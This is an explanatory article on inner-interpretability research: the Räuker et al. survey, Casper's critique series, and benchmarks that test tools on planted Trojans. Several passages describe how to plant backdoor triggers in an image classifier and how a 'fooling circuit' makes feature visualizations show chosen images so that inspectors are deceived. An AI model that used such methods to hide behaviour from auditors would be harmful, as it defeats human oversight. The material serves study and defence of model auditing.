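# Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's survey of inner interpretability, and Casper's Engineer's Interpretability Sequence

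## The survey, its classification of methods, and the posts that followed

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms people can understand, how an AI system arrives at its behaviour. Inner interpretability, one branch of this research, studies a neural network's internal parts, not just its inputs and outputs. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works from this branch, sorted them by the part of the network they explain, and concluded that the field was producing little of practical use. Stephen Casper, one of the four authors, developed this criticism further in a series of blog posts, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence.

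Tilman Räuker was working independently at the time, Anson Ho was at the research group Epoch, and Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were at MIT. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced Casper as a PhD student working with Hadfield-Menell on adversaries and interpretability. The four wrote the survey for AI researchers in general, with safety as the main concern, and posted a first version online in July 2022. The survey then appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, held in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023.

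Räuker et al. became more critical of the field as they revised the survey. In an early abstract they call for future work on "diagnostics, benchmarking, and robustness" and do not judge the field. In the December 2022 abstract they call the status quo "largely unproductive", and near the end of the later text they call for "a paradigm shift toward engineering".

### Why a test score is not enough

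Developers mostly judge a network by its score on a test set, which consists of examples they held back from training. Räuker and colleagues object that a good score doesn't imply a good solution. The inputs a system meets in use may differ from the test inputs, and the task the developers specified may not be quite the one they meant. Suppose that in both the training and test sets, every photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does. A network that detects grass will score as well as one that detects cows. If the grass is easier to see than the cow in some of the pictures, the grass detector will score better, and anyone who selects networks by score will pick it. Even a developer who suspects the flaw will have trouble fixing it without knowing where in the network it is.

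They see interpretability mainly as a way to find and repair such failures. They also hope it could help settle who is responsible when a system fails, and let people learn from networks that outperform them, an idea known as "microscope AI".

### The parts of a network

A neural network passes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of *neurons*. A simple neuron multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function $f$ to the total:

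$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's *activation*. Training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$ until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, one small set of weights slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Räuker et al. count a feature map as one neuron.

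A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector called the layer's *latent representation* of the input. *Ablation* means switching off part of the network, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero, to see how the network's behaviour changes. A *circuit* is a subnetwork that researchers say carries out a specific task.

Much of the survey concerns single neurons, and here the field has moved. After 2023 the *sparse autoencoder* largely replaced the neuron as the unit of study. It is a separate model that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features:

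$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present. There are many features, but a penalty during training pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to zero on any given input. Anthropic's researchers write in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a small set of active features then "explains" the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word). The team was still using the method in June 2026, but complained there that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, many of them about syntax and other matters irrelevant to safety.

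### What the survey covers and what it leaves out

Räuker and colleagues exclude methods that treat the network as a black box, methods that work on any kind of model, older symbolic AI and its hybrids with neural networks, and input attribution. Input attribution, which has a large literature, measures how much each part of an input, such as each pixel, contributed to the output, and often shows the result as a heat map. The survey does include work that applies the same mathematics to internal neurons. They chose these limits to keep the scope manageable and because they thought inner methods were particularly suited to modifying a network, reverse engineering it, or finding knowledge that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. They do not rank the excluded methods lower in general, but they criticise input attribution as a persistent source of misleading explanations.

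The survey groups the remaining methods under four targets. Within each group, *intrinsic* methods train a network to be easier to understand, and *post hoc* methods analyse it after training.

| Target | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Main hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning that ties weights to tasks | Weight masking | Many weights do not matter |
| Neurons | Continual learning that adds neurons for new tasks | Dataset exemplars, network dissection, feature synthesis, ablation, gradient-based attribution | Polysemantic and frivolous neurons |
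| Subnetworks | Sparse weights, modular designs | Dividing neurons into modules, circuit analysis | Hand-picked successes |
| Representations | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probing | Explanations that do not match what the network uses |

Methods from the two columns can be combined. For example, a researcher can train a network to be modular and then probe it. Räuker et al. found few studies of such combinations and considered this a missed opportunity. Circuit analysis, which has received a lot of attention from people who work on AI safety, is one of about twenty headings in the survey.

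**Weights.** Weight masking starts from a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The researcher picks a subtask, say recognising the digit 7, and attaches to each weight a multiplier $m_i$ between 0 and 1. A second round of training adjusts only the multipliers. A typical objective is

$$\min_m \; L(m \odot w) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $L$ is the error on the subtask, $m \odot w$ is the list of weights, each scaled by its multiplier, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a weight. Multipliers that end near zero remove their weights. The remaining weights form a subnetwork that can be interpreted as specialising in sevens.

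Most weights in a network may be dispensable, so explaining a particular weight may reveal nothing about how the network works. Räuker and colleagues cite pruning studies in which researchers deleted all but a very small fraction of the weights with little or no loss in performance, though they sometimes had to retrain the network a little afterwards. This redundancy is a problem for masking too. Masking shows that the weights it keeps are enough for the subtask, but a different set might have worked equally well, and the intact network may not depend on either.

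**Neurons.** Network dissection matches neurons to concepts using a dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears in each image. The researcher runs the images through the network, notes the regions where a neuron's activation is high, and compares them with the regions marked "dog", "wheel" and so on. Each concept's score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, and the neuron takes the label of the highest-scoring concept. Later versions allow logical combinations of labels, or use captioning models to write a description. None of these methods can find a concept that the dataset lacks.

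Dissection finds a correlation between a neuron and a concept, and ablation can test whether the relationship is causal. If a neuron is the network's only dog detector, switching it off should make the network worse at classifying dogs. The result can depend on which other neurons are off, so some researchers compute a Shapley value, which averages the neuron's effect over many combinations of the others. All of this is harder when neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, or frivolous, meaning their removal hardly changes what the network does.

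**Subnetworks.** Circuit analysis usually begins with the same single-neuron tools. The researcher works out what some neurons respond to, then traces how they affect one another, either by looking for large weights between them or by ablating one and seeing how the others change. For example, if a wheel detector and a window detector both feed strongly into a neuron that responds to cars, the researcher might propose that the three form a circuit for recognising cars from their parts. Researchers study neurons together because a neuron's role depends on its neighbours, so studying it alone can mislead.

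Explaining circuits takes many hours of expert effort even for small networks and simple tasks, which gives researchers ample opportunity to choose circuits that happen to be easy to explain. Räuker and colleagues would rather researchers explain neurons or subtasks chosen at random or by an adversary.

**Representations.** These methods study a layer's whole activation vector. Part of the survey covers disentanglement, which means arranging a representation so that separate features are easy to pick out. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular later, attempt this after the model is trained. Räuker et al. also report a proof that no unsupervised method can disentangle features without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. The sparsity penalty is such an assumption, so the proof doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders, but it does mean that their features partly reflect a choice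 by the researcher. Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, describes behaviours that Anthropic's team had mapped to specific vectors, subspaces and matrices by August 2026, but concedes that there was still no strong theory of what in the data and training gives rise to them.

Probing is the simplest of these methods and one of the most common in language research. It has three steps:

1. Collect examples that vary in some quality, such as sentences in the past and present tense.
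2. Run them through the network and record the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small model, the probe, to predict the quality from $h$, and check it on new examples.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, and classifies a sentence as past tense if the sum is above zero. If it classifies new sentences accurately, the layer carries information about tense.

Even if a probe can predict tense from $h$, the network may not use that information. The probe is a separate model trained on its own labels, and it can rely on any pattern in $h$ that correlates with tense, including one that the later layers ignore. For example, the early layers of a network that rates film reviews as favourable or hostile may well preserve tense because nothing in training removed it. A probe would find it there, yet erasing tense from $h$ might leave every rating unchanged. A failed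 probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for a small model to extract.

To show that a network uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene. Räuker and colleagues point to work that paired probes with manipulations of the data to measure their causal influence on the model's performance. Minneker (2026), in the university-style lecture *Interpretability*, also distinguishes the evidence that probes give from the causal evidence of patching, in which a researcher replaces activations from one run with activations from another. But a probe that reliably detects a concept can serve as an alarm whether or not the network uses that concept. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts chosen in advance.

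### Links to adversarial robustness and other fields

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Adversarial training adds such inputs to the training data to make the network more robust. Räuker and colleagues draw four links between this research and interpretability:

- More interpretable networks tend to be more robust. Much of the evidence comes from training that limits how sharply the output changes with the input, which is close to training for robustness directly, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.
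- More robust networks tend to be more interpretable. After adversarial training, for example, feature synthesis (constructing inputs that strongly activate a neuron) gives better results. The price may be some accuracy, because networks can profit from features that predict the right answer but are easy to attack.
- A researcher can use an interpretability tool to design new adversarial examples. If they work, the tool has found something real about the network.
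- Adversarial examples can themselves serve as interpretability tools, since they expose features that the network relies on.

In an early version of the survey, Räuker and colleagues add that methods for detecting Trojans can also serve as debugging tools. Trojans are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger.

The other links are looser. Continual learning, which aims to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones, often ties weights or neurons to particular tasks, which makes them easier to interpret. Modular networks let a researcher study one piece at a time. The survey cites conflicting evidence on compression, which should make a network easier to interpret by removing parts that do nothing. One study found the remaining neurons more interpretable, while another used dissection on pruned networks and found no improvement. There is also a link to the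 human visual system, since imitating some of its properties makes image networks more robust, and adversarially trained networks are better models of it.

### The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence

Casper published the first post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), on 9 February 2023, during the conference in Raleigh, and planned to add another every day or so until there were twelve. In it, Casper pointed to a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers and to the gap between that research and what engineers use. Casper called the opening claim, that the research is "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", "intentionally baitey", and took sole responsibility for the opinions.

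In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, parts I to III introduce the project, ask what "interpretability" means and criticise the field broadly. Part IV covers the input attribution methods that the survey left out. Parts V to VII discuss the AI safety community and its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned, and end with a challenge to the researchers who do it. Part VIII is about deceptive alignment, roughly the worry that a system might behave well during development and betray its developers later. Parts IX and X return to the links the survey drew between interpretability and other topics, beginning with adversaries. Part XI proposes future work, and part XII summarises the sequence. Casper later added part XIII on Anthropic's sparse autoencoder research as of May 2024, part XIV on whether mechanistic interpretability was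 about to become practically useful, and part XV on a new proof of concept.

Casper wrote these as a researcher within the field. He also co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. The paper set out what the field had yet to solve.

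## Why a plausible account of a neuron is not yet a finding

Researchers guess what a neuron detects by looking at the inputs that activate it most, comparing its activity with a set of labeled concepts, or constructing an image that activates it strongly. Räuker and colleagues complain that papers too often report this guess as a finding.

### How a neuron gets its label

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to look at dataset exemplars. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, ranks them by the neuron's activation and looks at the top ten or so. If they all show dogs, the researcher labels it a "dog neuron". But the images may also share fur, grass or a collar, and the ranking doesn't show which shared feature activates the neuron. The top ten also leave out images that activate the neuron only moderately.

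Network dissection replaces the researcher's eye with a score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and took the locations above that level as the neuron's region $M$. The overlap score for a concept whose marked region is $L$ is called intersection over union:

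$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels, "wheel" covers 300, and 120 pixels belong to both. The two regions together cover 200 + 300 − 120 = 380 pixels, so the score is 120/380, or about 0.32. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, because regions of the same sizes would pass with an overlap of only 20 pixels (20/480 is about 0.042), even with 90% of the neuron's region outside the wheel. They report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

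People only partly agreed with the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues took neurons that human raters had already found interpretable and asked raters whether each label described most of the image patches that activated the neuron. In the last convolutional layer of a place-recognition network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden had too few colour and texture concepts to describe what those neurons respond to.

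The best reason to label single neurons comes from a further experiment. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so in this network concepts line up with individual neurons much more than with random mixtures. The experiment doesn't show that the network uses any particular neuron in the way its label suggests.

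Feature visualization needs no dataset. The researcher searches for the image $x^*$ that maximizes the neuron's activation $a(x)$ minus a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

$R(x)$ is large for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The search starts from random noise. At each step a computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps. They found that without constraints the result is mostly high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but resembles nothing in real life. Their remedy was largely to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive those changes remain.

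The picture therefore depends on the constraint as well as on the neuron. If the constraint is a separate model of what natural images look like, the picture may be photorealistic, but it is hard to know which parts come from the neuron. The picture is also a single input at the extreme of the neuron's range.

Olah and colleagues had good reason to accept these drawbacks, because optimization can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies the cause in the dataset. For one neuron, optimization produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head. When they optimized for a varied set of images, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. Dataset exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and even included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

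### Neurons that defeat a label

Some neurons can't be described by a single label. Another neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars. Räuker and colleagues warn that explanations of such polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and cite work in which attackers exploited these neurons to fool a network. When the survey appeared, researchers had not settled why polysemantic neurons form. One hypothesis was that packing several features into a neuron lets a network represent information more efficiently. If so, polysemantic neurons are useful to the network even though they make it harder to interpret.

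Frivolous neurons cause a different problem, because a label may be right without explaining the network's behavior. In *Frivolous Units* (2019), Casper and colleagues studied prunable neurons, which a researcher can simply delete, and redundant neurons, which duplicate the work of others and can be merged by adjusting the weights. As networks grew, the number of frivolous neurons tended to grow faster than the networks themselves. An accurate description of a prunable dog detector would not explain how the network classifies dogs. Conversely, if two neurons detect dogs and either is enough, switching one off may change little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it had no role.

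A label can also hold on only one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came across an example in BERT, a language model from Google. Anyone who looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in a single dataset would have had a tidy explanation, but the explanation would have depended on the dataset. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

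To see how common this was, they ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers in its final layer's output for each sentence, treating each number as a neuron. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any patterns. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mix of neurons), and some held sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

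| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

So the patterns were real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the top few tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron encodes. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40.

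The random directions did as well as the neurons in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, whereas Bau and colleagues found that neurons did far better. The two studies used different kinds of network and different tests. Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept from a fixed list, while Bolukbasi and colleagues let people name any pattern they saw, which is a much easier standard to meet.

Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, but a researcher should expect most patterns found in one dataset to disappear in the others.

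### Tests of feature visualization

Casper mainly criticized *Feature Visualization* for relying on selected examples. The images on its cover are easy to describe, but Casper looked at arbitrary neurons in a public collection of visualizations and found typical ones much less clear. Casper also objected to the evidence for the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The car bonnets looked more like pool tables to Casper. Olah and colleagues had confirmed the synthesized images by comparing them with dataset exemplars, so Casper questioned why they didn't just use the exemplars.

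A reader replied that exemplars can confound features that optimization separates, as the article had already explained. Casper accepted that feature visualization can usefully supplement exemplars, but thought a test on a real task would have made a much stronger case. Olah and colleagues had themselves written that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

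Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had by then measured how much the images help people, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized reference images and 92% with natural exemplars, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with exemplars and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The main experiment had ten participants, and a second with 23 replicated the result, with no significant difference between experts and lay people.

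The study supports Casper's question about exemplars, but it doesn't support the suspicion that selected neurons make the method look better than it is. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment did slightly better on neurons picked for being easy to interpret than on neurons picked at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two features of the design limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the accuracies. The photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range, which made the choice as easy as possible. They also came from the same dataset as the exemplars, so anything that merely accompanied the true feature could still help participants answer. The advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed for optimization would matter most on images where the feature and its usual accompaniments don't appear together, and the experiment didn't include any.

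Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could make the visualizations lie. They built a "fooling circuit" around a neuron that responds to feathers, with activation $F$, and another that responds to donuts, with activation $D$. They added a classifier $E$ that gives 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to a new neuron

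$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1-E))$$

On a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero, $A = F$, and the neuron responds to feathers. During visualization, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero, $A = D$, and the optimizer produces a donut. Because the optimizer starts from noise, the classifier can easily tell the two cases apart, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues fitted such circuits to the whole last layer of an image classifier and could make its visualizations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The image classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

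Their other method needs no classifier. It works because synthesized images usually activate neurons far more strongly than natural images do. They added units that stay inactive until a neuron's activation exceeds anything a natural image produces. All 512 neurons of one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These attacks matter if a regulator wants to inspect a network that somebody else has trained. They don't show that visualizations mislead in ordinary networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also compared how an unaltered network processes photographs and synthesized images of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, similarity was close to 0, meaning that the network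 processed a synthesized cat and a photographed cat about as differently as it processed photographs of a cat and a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond any one visualization method. Suppose a perfect visualization shows the inputs that produce a neuron's highest and lowest activations, along with both values. A researcher who guesses the midpoint of those values for every new input will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no strategy is guaranteed to do better, because many functions share the same two extremes and differ everywhere else. The researcher isn't even guaranteed to be able to tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

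This result is about guarantees, so it is compatible with Borowski's participants doing much better than chance in practice. The images often help, but a researcher can't know from the image alone whether it helps in a particular case. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

### What would make the dog neuron a finding

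Casper and the survey use similar examples to show what better evidence would look like. Suppose a researcher visualizes a neuron and the picture looks like a dog. The "dog neuron" is still a hypothesis based on intuition. The researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more reliably to dogs than to other things. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, because the prediction could have failed. But a neuron that responds to fur would also pass the test, as would one that responds to both dogs and cars, or a frivolous neuron.

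Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron. The network stops recognising dogs, including dogs in pictures unlike its training data, and performs as before on everything else. Casper thinks the interpretation has proved useful only at this point, because it has let someone change the network in a predictable way. The result also rules out most of the alternative interpretations that survived the previous test. If the network had still recognised dogs, the result would have been harder to interpret, since another neuron might have taken over.

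Casper lists three kinds of useful task on which to judge an interpretation:

1. Predict how the system will behave on new kinds of input, for example by designing an adversarial example or finding a Trojan.
2. Control the system by editing it, for example to remove a Trojan or change one behaviour and leave the rest alone.
3. Replace the system, or part of it, with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program or a decision tree.

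Räuker and colleagues prefer randomly or adversarially chosen cases because hand-picked successes exaggerate how well a method works. They also worry that if researchers report only the computations that are easier for people to understand, the field will keep improving methods that can't explain anything complicated. They ask researchers to state plainly when a method works only in limited cases.

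To see how far published research fell short, Casper reviewed the four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, with "interpretability" in their titles. Casper judged that none tied its method to anything of practical value. One measured how training examples influence a generative model, and its evidence was a trivial check, some similar-looking images, and a weak anomaly detection test. Another proposed a logical language for describing models and tested only how fast it ran on decision trees. A third called its heat maps "obviously" better than the alternatives, which Casper didn't find obvious. The last tested its heat maps numerically, but compared them with a random baseline rather than earlier methods.

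Four papers are a small sample, and a search by title misses most work on neurons and circuits. Still, the selection rule kept Casper from picking easy targets. Casper also admitted making the same mistake in a study that evaluated ways of grouping neurons only by proxy measures.

A useful task also lets researchers compare interpretability with methods that aren't called interpretability. In *EIS II*, Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem responsible and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence. Another researcher edits the network as her hypothesis suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few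 black people and proposes more representative data. Retraining on such data mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that engineers shouldn't grade different kinds of solution "on different curves", so Bob's is the better fix even though Alice's work may be more impressive.

Because Casper invented the outcome, the parable can't show how often Bob would win. It also concerns a fault that anyone could spot by looking at the data, while interpretability is supposed to help most with faults that can't be found that way. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another defended judging young technologies by a separate standard, because early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in nearly every respect and people were right to be patient with them. That is a fair argument for continuing to fund a method, but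 not for using it on a problem that a simpler method already solves.

### Dead salmon

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had made this criticism before the survey appeared, arguing that reliance on intuition risked "illusory progress and misleading conclusions". Single-neuron methods were one of their two main examples. The problem has persisted since then.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons.

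Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT whose weights were random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Random weights scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so the probe could still use information about the words. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent opinion.

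They list reports of similar failures with heat maps, sparse autoencoders, circuits and methods that intervene on a network. They think the common cause is that many incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well, so a researcher who looks for an explanation will find one. Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because a large network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour on their own.

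One proposed first safeguard is to run every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and count only effects larger than those found in the copy. For probing, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar", and it is weaker than Casper's test because a frivolous neuron in a trained network could easily pass it.

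In their 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues come closer to Casper's standard and cite him on the harm that weak evaluation does. They propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability research. In a checklist, they ask researchers to name a concrete action, carry it out themselves on a realistic model, and show that it beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning without damaging other abilities. Like Casper, they don't want exploratory work to stop.

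They point to some successes, including methods for editing what a model has learned, but describe these as a small part of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues blame much of this on incentives, since a novel method can get published with no demonstrated use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

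## Testing interpretability tools on flaws planted in a network

Casper wants researchers to judge interpretability tools on useful tasks, such as finding hidden flaws. Their success at this is hard to score on an ordinary network, because nobody has a list of its flaws. Räuker and colleagues took up an earlier suggestion that someone plant a flaw in a network and score a tool on how well it helps another person find it. The person who planted the flaw knows the right answer, so a plausible but wrong explanation counts as a failure.

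The flaw is usually a Trojan. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to answer "orangutan" whenever a green star appears on a picture of a wallet. If the test set contains no green stars, the classifier's score will look normal. A heat map can only highlight what is in a picture, and a search for dataset exemplars can only return pictures from the dataset, so neither will reveal the star. Feature synthesis builds its inputs from scratch, so it could produce the star even if nobody had thought to look for one.

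### A benchmark of twelve Trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned the proposal into a benchmark. They took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained it for two more passes over data they had tampered with. This planted four Trojans of each of three types:

- **Patch.** They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into 1 in 3,000 training images and changed the label to a randomly chosen target class.
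- **Style.** They redrew 1 in 3,000 images in a texture such as jellybeans or elephant skin, and changed the label.
- **Natural feature.** They left the pixels alone and relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained a certain object. The network learned to call pictures with forks in them cicadas.

Half of the patch and style Trojans were designed to work only on one class of picture, like the star on the wallet, because real failures often come from unusual combinations. Planting the Trojans lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. On new images, the patches produced the target class 92–98% of the time, the styles 82–100%, and the natural features only 31–43%.

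Casper and colleagues then tried nine synthesis methods. TABOR, an existing Trojan detector, searches for a small pattern that turns images into the target class. Four methods are versions of feature visualization. They visualize either the output neuron for the target class or ten inner neurons that strongly promote it, using either wave patterns (Fourier) or a small drawing network (CPPN) to build the image. An adversarial patch is optimized to produce the target class wherever it is pasted. Robust feature-level adversaries are similar, but the optimizer adjusts the activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, so the patches look more like objects. A new variant retrains the generator to produce many such patches.

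The last method, SNAFUE, was also new. It compares the latent representations of synthetic adversarial patches with those of 265,457 pieces of real photographs. It then tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that best fool the network.

For each Trojan, people saw ten images from one method and picked the trigger from eight options. A different group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, which would be 12.5% with random guessing.

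| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualization, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
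| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

TABOR and three of the four feature visualization methods did poorly. The fourth did much better, although it visualizes the same output neuron as one of the three and differs only in how it builds the image. Images of inner neurons helped less than images of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network uses many neurons at once to recognise a trigger, and that several of the neurons that promote a class are unrelated to the trigger.

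No single method reached 50% on average. Combining all nine gave the best average, but its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. Results also varied widely between flaws. With the retrained generator, all 100 people identified the sandwich but only one identified the fork, while 98 identified the fork with the original version. An engineer couldn't have known in advance which version to use, and this is a practical reason to use several methods.

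People did best on natural features, even though those triggers were the least reliable. Part of the gap may come from the test format, because the answer options were words for natural features and pictures for the other triggers. No method worked for style triggers. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but it was less accurate and less consistent than they were.

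The benchmark includes an easier test for input attribution methods, using images that already contain a patch trigger. Casper and colleagues measured how well the heat maps from 16 methods correlated with the patch's location, and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average, but most of the 16 failed to locate the patch clearly.

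### The 2024 competition

The organisers of a follow-up competition offered $4,000 for a new method that beat the record, which *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives as the 49% that people achieved with all nine methods together. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the runners-up in order: a method that refines a rough trigger with an image-generating model, a method that produces captions instead of images, and a form of feature visualization with very few constraints.

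A second challenge was to name four secret natural-feature triggers by any means.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun et al., retrained generator | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Nicolson, captions | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moore et al., refined trigger | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
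| Tagade and Rumbelow, feature visualization | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The target classes are in brackets. In some of its wrong answers, SNAFUE probably found ordinary features of the target class instead of the planted feature, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Both perfect entries avoided this problem by comparing the Trojaned network with a clean one. Someone looking for a flaw that arose naturally may have no clean copy to compare with.

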